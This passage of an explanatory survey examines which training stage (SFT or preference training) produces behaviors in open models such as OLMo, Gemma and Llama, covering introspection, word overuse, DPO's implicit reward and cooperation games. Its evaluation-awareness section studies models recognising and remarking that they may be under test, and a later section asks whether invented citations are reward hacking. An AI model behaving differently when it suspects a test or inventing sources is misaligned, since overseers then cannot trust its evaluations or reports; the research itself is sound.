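
F − B = 38.2 − (−2.7) = 40.9

The rerun closed 7.3 of the 40.9 points, or about 18 percent, but this doesn't show how much of the gap came from Google's preference training. That would require P − S, the change that Google's preference stage made to Google's SFT checkpoint, if there were such stages. The rerun started from a different model and used another developer's data. It was also small, and larger runs or better preference pairs might have closed more of the gap. The remaining 34 points therefore don't measure the effect of the other stages.

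The test settings also favored the official model. Macar and colleagues chose the layer and injection strength at which Gemma's final model most often reported and named the injected concept, then used the same settings for the retrained models, which might have scored higher at another layer.

OLMo's official result is known, so it gives some idea of how far off a rerun can be. Rerunning DPO from the right checkpoint, with pairs from the right dataset, raised the score by 25.9 points, compared with 21.3 for the official stage. The rerun overestimated the official effect by about a fifth, despite using far fewer pairs. An outsider without OLMo's SFT checkpoint would have had to start from the base model, as with Gemma. They would have reached +8.4, close to the official +9.8, and might have concluded that the whole change came from DPO, even though the rerun skipped SFT and so couldn't measure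 its effect.

The lack of Gemma checkpoints also splits the paper's evidence between two model families. Macar and colleagues studied the internal mechanism mainly in Gemma, because researchers had already published tools for analyzing its activations. Their evidence about training stages comes mainly from OLMo. They showed that parts of the mechanism were much weaker or absent in Gemma's base model, and so developed in post-training. Linking those parts to preference training requires assuming that both families acquired the behavior in the same way.

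Results from other models suggest that post-training may not always have this effect. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials with Meta's largest Llama 3.1 chat model. This test was stricter because the model also had to name the concept. It also used a compressed version of the model and only two concepts, which is a small sample, since the final Gemma model never detected 63 of the 500 concepts that Macar and colleagues tried. The Llama post tentatively attributes Claude's better results to Anthropic's particular post-training, which outsiders can't rerun to check.

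### Evaluation awareness changes mostly at SFT

Evaluation awareness is a counterexample to one conclusion the introspection result might suggest, that behaviors involving a model's own situation generally come from preference training. The term covers both a model's internal distinction between tests and ordinary use and remarks in its output that it may be under test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, measured both in the base, SFT, DPO and final Think versions of OLMo 3.

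To measure the internal distinction, they used a probe, which is a direction in the model's activations. They calculated it from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether they described a real user or an evaluator, then tested whether it separated real conversations from questions in an honesty test. The probe already worked to some extent in the base models, improved markedly at SFT, and then stayed about the same. Its direction also changed very little after SFT. The cosine similarity between the directions in the post-trained checkpoints was at least 0.998, while their similarity to the base model's direction was only about 0.72 at 7B and 0.83 at 32B.

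*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found a similar pattern with a different probe, one for information given in the prompt. In OLMo 2 7B, the probe's accuracy rose from 78.7 to 95.3 percent at SFT, then leveled off.

Heidari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate 3,000 outputs from each checkpoint for remarks about being tested. The table shows the percentage with at least a weak sign of evaluation awareness.

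| Checkpoint | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| SFT | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| DPO | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Think (RLVR) | 3.2 | 6.1 |

SFT caused the largest rise in both models, though RLVR added almost as much in the 32B model. With a second, much looser set of judging instructions, the main rise also came at SFT. Those instructions flagged 57 to 67 percent of the post-trained models' outputs, most of which merely discussed the role or instructions in the prompt.

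Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, found a less steady trend in the 32B Think models. They gave each checkpoint 444 harmful or adversarial requests and checked its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. These remarks were rare in the base model and common after SFT. DPO sharply reduced them, and RLVR raised them again, by about half on average between the first and last RLVR checkpoints tested. Heidari and colleagues saw no drop at DPO for the 32B model, perhaps because the two studies used different prompts and judging rules.

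The training answers likely explain the rise at SFT. On 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and DPO data, 21 percent of DeepSeek-R1's SFT answers contained such remarks, compared with 8 percent of the chosen DPO answers and 1.6 percent of the rejected ones. These datasets are for the 7B Think model, although the checkpoints were 32B. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that DPO reduced the remarks because even its chosen answers had fewer of them than the SFT data. A commenter on their post objects that DPO responds to the difference between chosen and rejected answers, and that this difference should have made the remarks more common.

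The objection fits the delta-learning experiments, in which the difference between chosen and rejected answers mattered more than their absolute level. But the answers also differ in many other ways, and one of these could have reduced the remarks as a side effect. Researchers could test this by rerunning preference training from the published Think-SFT checkpoint, using new pairs in which the chosen and rejected answers both contain such remarks as often as the SFT answers do. If the remarks still became rarer, something other than a low frequency in the preference data must be able to reduce them.

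The two OLMo results come from different branches. The introspection study followed the Instruct models, while the evaluation studies followed Think. Their DPO stages used different pairs, so differences in the data as well as the behavior may explain the contrast. Still, an outsider who assumed that evaluation awareness first appeared at DPO, as positive introspection scores did, would have chosen the wrong stage, and testing only the final model would not have revealed the mistake. Heidari and colleagues also found an internal distinction between tests and ordinary use in Google's Gemma 4 31B, but that result doesn't show when the distinction arose.

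### Recreating a checkpoint from a known recipe

Reruns can be much more informative when the developer has published the recipe. The remarks about testing were already common early in SFT, so the change may have happened within the first steps. The Hugging Face repository *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, from cbai-eval-awareness, contains checkpoints from a rerun of the first 100 steps of Ai2's 32B Think-SFT run. The rerun used Ai2's training software and the same data in the same order. Its checkpoints are from steps 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, so researchers can look for when the remarks begin.

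The OLMo rerun approximates checkpoints from Ai2's own training run, whereas the Gemma rerun tested a substitute recipe. Small differences in hardware or software could still make the OLMo rerun's weights diverge from Ai2's originals. Continuing the rerun to a later step with a published Ai2 checkpoint would show how closely the two match.

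## Overused words in Llama: reasoning from the base and final models alone

Rerunning a missing stage, as Macar and colleagues did for Gemma, requires preference data and computing power. It is much easier to compare the base and final models and draw conclusions from the difference. Two researchers at Florida State University did this to explain why chatbots overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate", and concluded that preference training could be a primary cause. Their comparison shows that Llama's vocabulary changed during post-training, but SFT could explain the change just as well.

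### Finding the overused words

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, started with 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They compared how often each word appeared in 2020, before chatbots were common, and in early 2024. About 7,300 words had become significantly more frequent. Starting with the largest increases, they skipped words with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", until they had 50 words without one.

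They then had ChatGPT-3.5 summarize 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were also significantly more frequent in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals. "Delves", for example, had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words in PubMed, and ChatGPT used it 183 times per million.

ChatGPT might have used these words only as often as they appeared in its pretraining text. Juzek and Ward didn't have that text, so they checked preprints, news and Wikipedia, where most of the words were far rarer than in ChatGPT's abstracts. They also found no sign that the words were especially common in any one national variety of English. These checks make pretraining a less likely explanation and leave post-training as the main candidate.

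### Comparing Llama models

OpenAI had not published a base model for ChatGPT, so Juzek and Ward used Meta's Llama 2 7B, which has a base and a chat version. At this stage they measured the models' entropy per word, rather than counting words, on the human abstracts and on ChatGPT's versions. They then repeated the test with two newer pairs of models. The last column of the table shows how much further entropy fell on ChatGPT's abstracts than on the human ones.

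| Models | Human abstracts, base → chat | ChatGPT's abstracts, base → chat | Extra fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.616 → 1.051 | 1.633 → 0.886 | 0.182 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.862 → 1.174 | 1.928 → 1.165 | 0.075 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.854 → 1.731 | 1.838 → 1.653 | 0.062 |

The chat models had lower entropy on both kinds of text, and the drop was larger for ChatGPT's. But low entropy doesn't show that a model gave "delve" a high probability, since the high probability may belong to another word. ChatGPT's abstracts also differ from human ones in many ways besides these 21 words. Juzek and Ward acknowledged this and named fine-tuning and RLHF together as possible causes.

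In their next study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts to Llama 3.2 3B and its Instruct version, with the same request to continue the article. They used GPT-4o to remove repetition and commentary from the outputs, which left about 2.3 million words from the base model and 2.2 million from Instruct. The table shows uses per million words for five of the words that Instruct used more often than the base model.

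| Word | Base | Instruct | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced (adjective) | 0.6 | 51.4 | 84 times |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 49 times |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 29 times |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 27 times |
| secondly | 6.1 | 103.4 | 17 times |

Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did. All but one of them were also more frequent in Instruct's text than in the real second halves of the abstracts. The 814 words included 28 of 32 that earlier research had described as typical of chatbots. This is good evidence that Llama acquired much of its chatbot vocabulary in the training that followed the base model.

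The size of each increase is less certain. The base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, which is only one or two uses in a text of 2.3 million words, so one more use would have cut the ratio of 84 by a third or a half. "Radar" is on the list because a few of the abstracts were about radar, and Instruct stayed on the subject while the base model drifted away. Some of the difference in vocabulary therefore comes from Instruct being better at the task.

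### Asking people to choose

If preference training caused the overuse, the people who compared answers should have favored texts with these words. Both studies tested this with volunteers, because Meta and OpenAI have not published their raters' choices for these models.

For the first experiment, Juzek and Ward recruited 201 people from India. Each participant judged five pairs of abstracts, mixed with other items. For each pair, ChatGPT-3.5 wrote two abstracts of the same paper, one with at least three of the 21 words and one with none. Across the 607 usable ratings, participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.174).

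In half of the pairs, "delve" appeared in the opening sentence of one abstract. Participants rejected that abstract about 58 percent of the time. In the other pairs, they chose the abstract with the overused words about 52 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Juzek and Ward suspected that some participants already associated "delve" with AI. They also criticized their own method, because making ChatGPT use "surpasses" in an abstract where the word doesn't fit makes the abstract worse.

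The second experiment avoided forced words. Llama Instruct wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from lists of keywords. Juzek and Ward discarded versions that were too long or too short, and any that contained one of the 21 words from the first study. They gave each remaining version a score:

score = Σ (i/b − 1) / 10

Here i and b are a word's rates in the Instruct and base texts, and the sum covers every word in the abstract. One use of "nuanced" adds about 8.3 points. The 30 pairs selected were those with the largest gaps between an abstract's highest- and lowest-scoring versions. The higher-scoring versions averaged 7.2 and the lower-scoring ones 1.7.

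They recruited 400 participants, 90 percent of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. After they excluded 187 people, mostly for failing attention checks, 4,039 ratings remained. Participants chose the high-scoring version 52.4 percent of the time (chi-square test, p < 0.01).

That test treats every rating as independent, although each participant rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received more than 100 ratings. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. It gave the same 52.4 percent with a z-value of 33.2, but this z-value measures the distance from zero rather than from an even split of 50 percent. Dividing 52.4 by 33.2 gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the result is about 1.5 standard errors above an even split. Chance alone would produce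 a gap that large about one time in eight.

"Nuanced" also fits the theory poorly. It had the largest increase of any word, yet participants chose the high-scoring version only 46.6 percent of the time when that version contained it, compared with 54.5 percent for the other pairs. They may have learned to distrust "nuanced" as a sign of AI, like "delve", and if so, Meta's raters could have felt differently a year or two earlier, but the experiment can't test this.

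### SFT as a rival explanation

Even a strong preference for these words wouldn't show which training stage caused it. Juzek and Ward acknowledged that Llama Instruct also differs from the base model in instruction tuning, tool use and safety training. They discounted these differences because none was known to cause overuse of words, citing supplementary materials on instruction tuning. That is a weak reason to exclude SFT, since few researchers had been able to test it separately. Their first study had listed fine-tuning examples as a possible cause.

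SFT could add the overused words if another chatbot wrote the example answers. In the first study, GPT-4o-mini used "underscores" 1,049 times per million words, compared with about five in PubMed abstracts, and a smaller check of GPT-4o gave similar results. GPT-4o wrote many of Tülu 3's SFT answers, so a model trained on them could learn to overuse "underscores" before any preference training. Meta has not published its SFT examples, so outsiders can't count how often these words appear in them.

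Raters can also influence SFT. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on answers that people had rated highly, and if those raters liked "delve", the training examples would have contained more of it. Experiments that ask people to choose between texts would give the same result whether their preferences entered the model through SFT or DPO.

Both SFT and DPO seem to contribute to habits of this kind where researchers have tracked them through the training stages. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) counted a Mandarin construction equivalent to "not X, but Y", which Chinese readers regard as typical of AI writing. It became more frequent from the base model to the SFT checkpoint in all five model families, and again after DPO in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, the two families with DPO checkpoints. Chosen answers in the preference data also contained it more often than rejected ones, by 14.7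 percent for Tülu 3 and 26.5 percent for OLMo 2.

The construction was rare in these models, with ten of the 12 checkpoints using it less than once per 20,000 Chinese characters, and Peng and colleagues stress that their evidence is observational. Its use still rose at both stages, which makes it hard to assume that SFT did not affect Llama's vocabulary.

The evidence for English is less direct. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) isolated a component of AI-like style in the activations of Tülu 3 and OLMo checkpoints. Its effect was largest at SFT in most kinds of text, but it was larger after DPO in OLMo's scientific abstracts, the kind of text in which people noticed "delve".

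### The missing term

Let b, s and f be the probabilities that the base model, the SFT checkpoint and the final model give to the same answer after the same prompt. Then

log(f/b) = log(s/b) + log(f/s)

This is the earlier sum of changes written with logarithms, and the base and final models again give only the left side. Logarithms turn products of ratios into sums, which suits probabilities because training often increases a small probability by a large factor. The equation holds for a single word or a whole answer, whose log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

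Suppose that at some point in a sentence the base model gives "delve" a probability of 0.1 percent and the final model gives it 3 percent, so the word has become 30 times likelier. At least three histories fit. (The logarithms are natural ones.)

| Probability after SFT | Change at SFT | Change at preference training | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 times | 3 times | 2.30 + 1.10 = 3.40 |
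| 0.3% | 3 times | 10 times | 1.10 + 2.30 = 3.40 |
| 6% | 60 times | half | 4.09 − 0.69 = 3.40 |

In the last row, preference training made the word rarer, so a developer who blamed that stage and shortened it would get more "delve". Llama's actual use of "underscore" increased 29-fold, about as much as in this example, and the two published models aren't enough to tell which row is closest to what happened.

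The endpoints do limit how much the stages after SFT can have reduced a probability. The SFT probability s is at most 1, so f/s is at least f. If the final model gives a stock answer with a probability of 90 percent, those stages can't have reduced it by more than a tenth. For a single word at 3 percent, they could have reduced it to one thirty-third of its SFT level, so the limit is of little use here.

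If reinforcement learning follows DPO, the sum needs a third term. With d for the probability after DPO,

log(f/b) = log(s/b) + log(d/s) + log(f/d)

A researcher with the SFT checkpoint but not the DPO checkpoint would know only the sum of the last two terms.

### The reward implied by DPO

The ratio f/s also has a meaning of its own. Let r(y) be the reward for answer y. The model with the best balance of reward and KL penalty in RLHF gives that answer a probability of

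f(y) = s(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities of all possible answers to the prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log( f(y)/s(y) ) + β log Z

The last term is the same for every answer to one prompt, so it cancels when you compare two answers. DPO relies on this to train without a separate reward model. The first term, which Blank and colleagues call DPO's implicit reward, shows which of two answers preference training favored. It can't rank answers to different prompts, because Z changes with the prompt.

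A researcher without the SFT checkpoint s might compare the final model f with the base model b instead. But β log(f/b) equals β log(s/b) plus β log(f/s), so the result mixes what the model learned by imitating examples with what it learned from preferences. This can put two answers in the wrong order. Suppose "delve" goes from 0.1 percent in the base model to 6 percent after SFT and 3 percent after DPO, while "explore" stays at 2 percent after SFT and rises to 4 percent after DPO. DPO halved "delve" and doubled "explore", but the comparison with the base model shows "delve" increasing 30 times and "explore" only 2 times.

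Training a model to imitate the chosen answers can have different effects from training it to prefer them, as Blank and colleagues found for sycophantic agreement in OLMo 3. The formula is also exact only for a model trained to the optimum, and f must come from the checkpoint immediately after preference training. If f comes from a checkpoint after RLVR, the ratio includes the effect of RLVR too.

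The same equations help to judge whether a slight preference could cause a large increase, as Juzek and Ward propose. DPO assumes that the chance of a rater choosing one answer over another is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards. A 52.4 percent preference means a reward gap of about 0.096. With β = 0.1, the optimal model would raise the odds of the favored text by a factor of exp(0.96), or about 2.6. A 29-fold increase would require a preference of about 58 percent, or a smaller β.

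Small preferences can therefore have large effects, although the one measured here looks too small to do so at this β. The paired abstracts also differed in several words, so the preference for any one word is even smaller. Real training can overshoot this optimum. For example, DPO that favored answers with three headings over answers with two produced a model that used 81.

### The same problem with weights

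Researchers can also subtract one model's weights from another's. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, used the difference to improve models without any further training. If θ stands for all of a model's weights, with S for the SFT checkpoint and F for the model after preference training, the new model is

θ(new) = θ(F) + α [ θ(F) − θ(S) ]

The number α, between 0.1 and 0.5 in the main tests, sets how much further to move the model in the direction that preference training took. The method works only if moving further in that direction still improves the answers. The step must also be small, which it usually is because preference training leaves most models close to their SFT checkpoints. Across 12 models with published SFT checkpoints, length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose by up to 4.5 points, with the largest gain for Tülu 2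 70B, from 21.2 to 25.7.

The difference in weights reflects everything the model learned in preference training, including side effects. For one DPO model, even a small α made answers much longer without a lasting gain in quality. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which preferred answers averaged 319 tokens and rejected answers 277. A researcher with the SFT checkpoint might use the method to magnify a habit such as overusing "delve" and see whether preference training had encouraged it.

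With the base model in place of the SFT checkpoint, the formula becomes

θ(F) + α [ θ(F) − θ(B) ] = θ(F) + α [ θ(F) − θ(S) ] + α [ θ(S) − θ(B) ]

and the last term pushes the model further along the path of SFT as well. Take a single weight that is 0.10 in the base model, 0.30 after SFT and 0.34 in the final model, with α = 0.5. Extrapolating from the SFT checkpoint gives 0.36, while extrapolating from the base gives 0.46, a step six times as large and mostly in the direction of SFT.

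Zheng and colleagues could not apply the method to Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma or Qwen because their developers had published the final models but not the SFT checkpoints. They tried four other kinds of pair, but none helped.

| Starting model | Later model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B base | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | Worse answers |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, from a different base | Collapse |
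| OpenChat 3.5 | OpenChat 3.5-0106, from the same base | No improvement |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | Gemma 1.1 7B Instruct | No improvement |

They suggest that the first pair failed because SFT doesn't directly optimize for what people prefer, so going further in its direction doesn't help. They classed the later Mistral model in that pair as an SFT model, and no pair combined a base model with a preference-trained final one, which is what most outsiders have. The formula gives reason to expect poor results from such a pair, but this experiment didn't test one.

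### What two models can establish

Comparing a base model with its final model can show that a behavior didn't originate in post-training. If the base model produces the behavior about as often under the same prompt and sampling settings, post-training wasn't needed to create it. This was true of the story about LaMDA's lawyer, which OpenAI's base model also tended to end with someone leaving. The comparison can't show that the behavior came from the pretraining text, because midtraining may have included chatbot answers. Equal rates can also result from changes during post-training that canceled each other out.

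Comparing only the base and final models can also show that a behavior changed somewhere in post-training, provided that the developer trained the final model from that base, the samples are large enough, and the prompts match. Matching the prompts can be difficult. Anand and colleagues had base and final models continue the same human-written openings and kept only continuations of similar length. Pangram, a commercial detector, labeled 98.5 percent of the final models' texts as AI-written but only 9.2 percent of the base models'.

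But the final models had received the opening in a chat template, while the base models had received it as plain text. When Anand and colleagues gave plain text to both versions of three models, the final versions still had higher detection rates, by 50.7 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 30.8 for Qwen2.5 7B and 89.9 for Gemma 2 9B. So format explained part of the original difference, and post-training explained the rest. The researchers say their comparison can't identify which part of post-training was responsible.

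If the developer has also published a reward model, outsiders can test whether it favors the behavior. They edit an answer so that only that feature changes, then compare the scores. Peng and colleagues did this with five reward models, rewriting "not X, but Y" as "Y, not X". They looked at cases where the sentence was correct but the context didn't call for a contrast. Excluding ties, three of the models scored the original order higher in 68 to 77 percent of these cases. A fourth favored the original order more weakly, and the fifth, InternLM2's reward model, favored the rewritten version.

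Because reward models disagree, the test reveals little about a lineage unless the developer trained it with that reward model. Even then, a higher score shows only whether the reward favored the construction. The size of the effect depends on how often the SFT checkpoint already produced the construction, on β and on how long training lasted. For Llama 3.2, Juzek and Ward's experiment used participants' choices in place of the missing reward model, and outsiders can't check how closely those choices match the preferences that Meta used.

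## Using open models to explain closed ones

Juzek and Ward compared the base and final versions of Llama 3.2, but outsiders can't do this for a closed product. A common workaround is to document a behavior in closed products, then test the checkpoints of an open family such as OLMo 2 or Tülu 3 to see at which training stage the behavior changes. The same stage may be responsible in the closed product, but this method doesn't establish that.

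That conclusion rests on four assumptions:

- The open and closed models behave in the same way, and don't just share a label such as "sycophancy".
- Their developers used similar training stages in a similar order.
- The training data were alike in whatever respect affects the behavior.
- The result still holds at the size of the closed model, which is usually undisclosed and probably much larger.

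Four studies from late 2026 make it possible to check these assumptions. The researchers are mostly careful not to draw the conclusion, but readers easily could.

### The same label for different failures

In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) studied goal displacement, in which a model offers warmth and reassurance in place of the help a user asked for. Suppose someone who has just lost a job asks what to do first. A model shows goal displacement if it suggests taking time to process the loss and never mentions unemployment benefits. To score an answer, raters mentally delete every purely supportive sentence and judge what remains. If little of substance is left, the answer counts as displaced.

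Two kinds of scenario, with 65 examples of each, invite this failure. In one, a calm user has a goal that some hard fact rules out, such as a 52-year-old who wants to become a neurosurgeon. In the other, the user faces a hard fact and is distressed. For example, an only child whose mother has just died asks whether they will inherit her $80,000 debt.

Across distressed and calm users, GPT-4o gave displaced answers 17.0 percent of the time and GPT-4o-mini 32.3 percent. Ariel and Laban did not have OpenAI's base models, so they could not tell how much each training stage contributed to these rates. They used OLMo 2 7B instead. Its rate for distressed users was 52.3 percent both in the base model and after SFT, then 13.8 percent after DPO. The table compares the two families. The OLMo 2 figures for calm users are calculated from the published overall rates.

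| Model | Calm user (%) | Distressed user (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.8 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.3 | 12.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B base | 9 | 52.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B DPO | 2 | 13.8 |

The OpenAI models failed mostly with calm users, and OLMo 2 failed mostly with distressed ones. The large drop at DPO therefore does little to explain why GPT-4o-mini fails in half of the calm scenarios, a failure that OLMo 2 rarely showed even before post-training.

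The scoring also differed. People scored the OpenAI models' answers, while two language models scored the OLMo 2 checkpoints' answers, with a human check. On a sample of answers from the main comparison, these judges agreed only moderately with independent human raters about displacement (a weighted kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The 38-point fall is probably too large to come from judging errors alone.

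Goal displacement is also easy to confuse with social sycophancy, in which a model protects the user's self-image. In a separate check of 80 answers, human raters found 28 sycophantic and six displaced, but only three were both. Yang and colleagues found that social sycophancy rose sharply at SFT in OLMo 3, whereas OLMo 2's displacement rate with distressed users did not change at SFT. These are different OLMo generations, but a researcher who treated the two behaviors as one could easily have attributed them to the wrong training stage.

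### Families that show a change but not its stage

Ariel and Laban checked their OLMo 2 result against other open models. Displacement fell from 26.9 percent in the Qwen 2.5 base model to 6.9 percent in its Instruct version, and from 14.6 to 6.9 percent between versions 0.2 and 0.3 of Mistral 7B. They say the direction of change is the same across architectures, which is true of the total change. But the Qwen models are a base and a final model, so the whole improvement could have come during SFT, and the Mistral models are two successive releases. Only the OLMo 2 result supports the claim that preference training is the stage that reduces displacement.

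Closed models have the same limitation. Displacement fell from 17.0 percent in GPT-4o to zero in GPT-5.4, but OpenAI may have changed the pretraining data, the model size and every later training stage between the two. Ariel and Laban call the drop descriptive.

Laubrock had a similar mix of families when testing whether models can tell AI-written German texts from human ones. The measure, d′, comes from signal detection theory:

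d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

AUC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen AI text as more AI-like than a randomly chosen human text, and z converts a probability into a score on the normal curve. A model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5 and a d′ of 0. A negative d′ means the model tends to rate human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. The table gives the average change in d′ from base to final model over three collections of texts. For most families, this change was calculated from the published scores.

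| Family | Change in d′ | Checkpoints after each stage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.61 | No |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.45 | No |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.44 | No |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.36 | Yes |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.10 | Yes |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.06 | Yes |

The three families with the largest losses have no public stage checkpoints. Evidence about the stage comes from the families that changed least, and it may not hold for the others.

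Within those families, the decline came fairly consistently at SFT. On textbook summaries, OLMo 2 fell from −0.12 to −0.50 at SFT and Apertus from +0.43 to −0.04, and neither changed much afterward. On newspaper articles, both OLMo 3 branches and OLMo 2 also got worse at SFT, while Apertus did not clearly change at any stage. Results were least consistent on short chat messages, where SFT made Apertus worse but improved OLMo 2, and OLMo 3 Instruct got worse only at DPO.

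Laubrock swapped layers between base and SFT checkpoints and tested the resulting models on the textbook summaries. In Apertus, replacing the first eight of the base model's 32 layers with SFT layers was enough to remove its ability to tell the texts apart. In OLMo 2, replacing the first six layers produced the full loss of this ability. Putting the base models' early layers under the SFT models' upper layers restored the original performance.

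A second test copied activations between checkpoints at chosen places in the prompt. From layer 14 upward, the difference between base and SFT lay mostly in the question and answer cue that follow the text. Below layer 14, the activations for the text itself carried part of the difference in Apertus but none in OLMo 2. So even if two lineages changed at the same training stage, they may not have changed in quite the same way.

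### Seven lineages with every stage available

*CoopShift*, by Liu and colleagues, has a stronger design because all seven of its lineages include a base model, an SFT checkpoint and a model from a later stage. Its models are small, with 1.7 to 8 billion weights.

Copies of each model played seven games in which helping the group costs the individual. In the public goods game, for example, each player keeps a point or puts it into a pool that is multiplied and shared by everyone. Each game ran for 200 rounds, and players could see either the last two or the last 40. The table shows how many percentage points cooperation changed when players could see 40 rounds instead of two, averaged over the six games with two choices.

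| Lineage | Base | SFT | Later stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | +1.7 | −13.5 | −8.9 (DPO) |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.0 | −16.1 | −18.1 (DPO) |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | +0.9 | −5.6 | −9.7 (RL) |
| InternLM2 7B | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 (RLHF) |
| Nemotron-Cascade 8B | −6.0 | −10.9 | −19.7 (RLHF) |
| Tülu 3 8B | +1.4 | −6.0 | −12.9 (DPO) |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.3 | −2.4 | −4.4 (DPO) |
| Average | −1.2 | −8.1 | −10.9 |

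On average, a longer history lowered cooperation by about 1 point in the base models, 8 points after SFT and 11 points after later training, so SFT accounts for about 70 percent of the increase in this effect. In six of the seven lineages, the decline was larger at both post-trained stages than in the base model.

A researcher who studied only one of these lineages could have reached a different conclusion. In Nemotron-Cascade, later training added more to the decline than SFT did. In InternLM2, SFT made the decline smaller. DPO made the decline larger in Tülu 3 and smaller in OLMo 3. It also had opposite effects on sycophancy in those two lineages.

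The average also hides how little the lineages can predict about a new one. The SFT decline exceeded the base model's by 6.9 points on average, with a standard deviation of 7.3 between lineages. With n lineages, mean m, standard deviation s and t = 2.45 (the value for seven lineages), the 95 percent intervals are

average over lineages: m ± t × s × √(1/n)

one new lineage: m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

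The interval for the average effect runs from about −13.7 to −0.2, so SFT probably enlarges the decline on average. The interval for the effect in one more lineage runs from about −26 to +12, so that effect could easily have the opposite sign. Explaining a particular closed product requires the second interval, and using it assumes the product resembles these seven lineages.

Some of the base models may also not have been responding to the game. In the public goods game with a long history, the base models of SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3 contributed at least 98 percent of the time, whatever the payoffs, which left little room for a longer history to change their choices. In these lineages, SFT may have taught the model to respond to the game in the first place.

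The difference between checkpoints also depends on the kind of test. In single decisions, the later checkpoints contributed to the public pool 8.6 points more often than the SFT checkpoints, but in repeated play they contributed slightly less often. A researcher who used the open models' repeated games to explain a closed chatbot's single decision would be comparing different behaviors.

### Shared data and shared teachers

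Invented references are a well-known problem in closed products. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* cites earlier estimates that 55 percent of GPT-3.5's references and 18 percent of GPT-4's were invented. Its own evidence on training stages comes from the open models Tülu 3 8B and 70B and OLMo 2 13B.

The study registered its main hypothesis before collecting data: if training rewards answers that merely look well sourced, invented references should increase most on questions whose real sources are obscure. Some of the 900 questions had obscure sources, some had well-known ones, and some had no correct source. On the obscure questions, the estimated share of answers with an invented reference rose from 4.8 percent in the base models to 56.7 percent in the final ones. But the rise was not significantly steeper than on questions with well-known sources, so the hypothesis failed.

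Most of the rise in invented references came at SFT. Compared with the base models, the odds of an invented reference were about 10 times as high after SFT, 17 times as high after DPO, and still 17 times as high after the last stage. On a logarithmic scale, SFT accounts for about 81 percent of the increase. Part of the increase at SFT is due to the models learning to cite. OLMo 2's base model gave a citation in 5.3 percent of its answers, and its SFT checkpoint did so in 54.9 percent.

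The three lineages that agree on SFT are not independent, which weakens their agreement as evidence. The two Tülu 3 models share a training recipe. The study counts OLMo 2's recipe as separate, but Laubrock identifies the SFT data of OLMo 2 7B as the Tülu 3 set. If the 13B model used the same set or a close variant, all three lineages may have learned to invent references from largely the same examples.

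The shared examples also come partly from a closed model, since GPT-4o wrote many of the Tülu 3 answers. A student model can learn during SFT a habit that its teacher acquired in preference training, as may have happened with text-davinci-002. Studying open students of a closed model will therefore tend to suggest that a habit came from SFT, whichever stage produced it in the teacher.

Small differences in data can also change the direction of an effect. Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2's base model on 20,000 of its original SFT conversations, with and without about 2,000 added judgments of whether a person or an AI wrote a news text. The added labels were all correct, and they improved the model's answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but inverted them on chat messages. Outsiders are unlikely to know whether a closed developer's SFT data contain a few thousand examples like these.

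The citation study also planned to test closed models, but its final set of models included none, and its findings don't cover them. An earlier exploratory phase included one small closed model, which invented references about 2 points less often when asked for citations than when asked for a long answer. The post-trained open models invented references 28 points more often when asked for citations. One exploratory result is weak evidence, but this is the study's only direct comparison between open and closed models.

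### Small stand-ins for large models

Model size affects some of these behaviors more than others. In Ariel and Laban's tests, open models with up to 8 billion parameters gave displaced answers to distressed users 33.3 percent of the time, compared with 15.4 percent for open models with at least 32 billion. The difference was much smaller for the reverse failure, giving unwanted advice to someone who only wants to be heard, where the rates were 31.7 and 25.7 percent.

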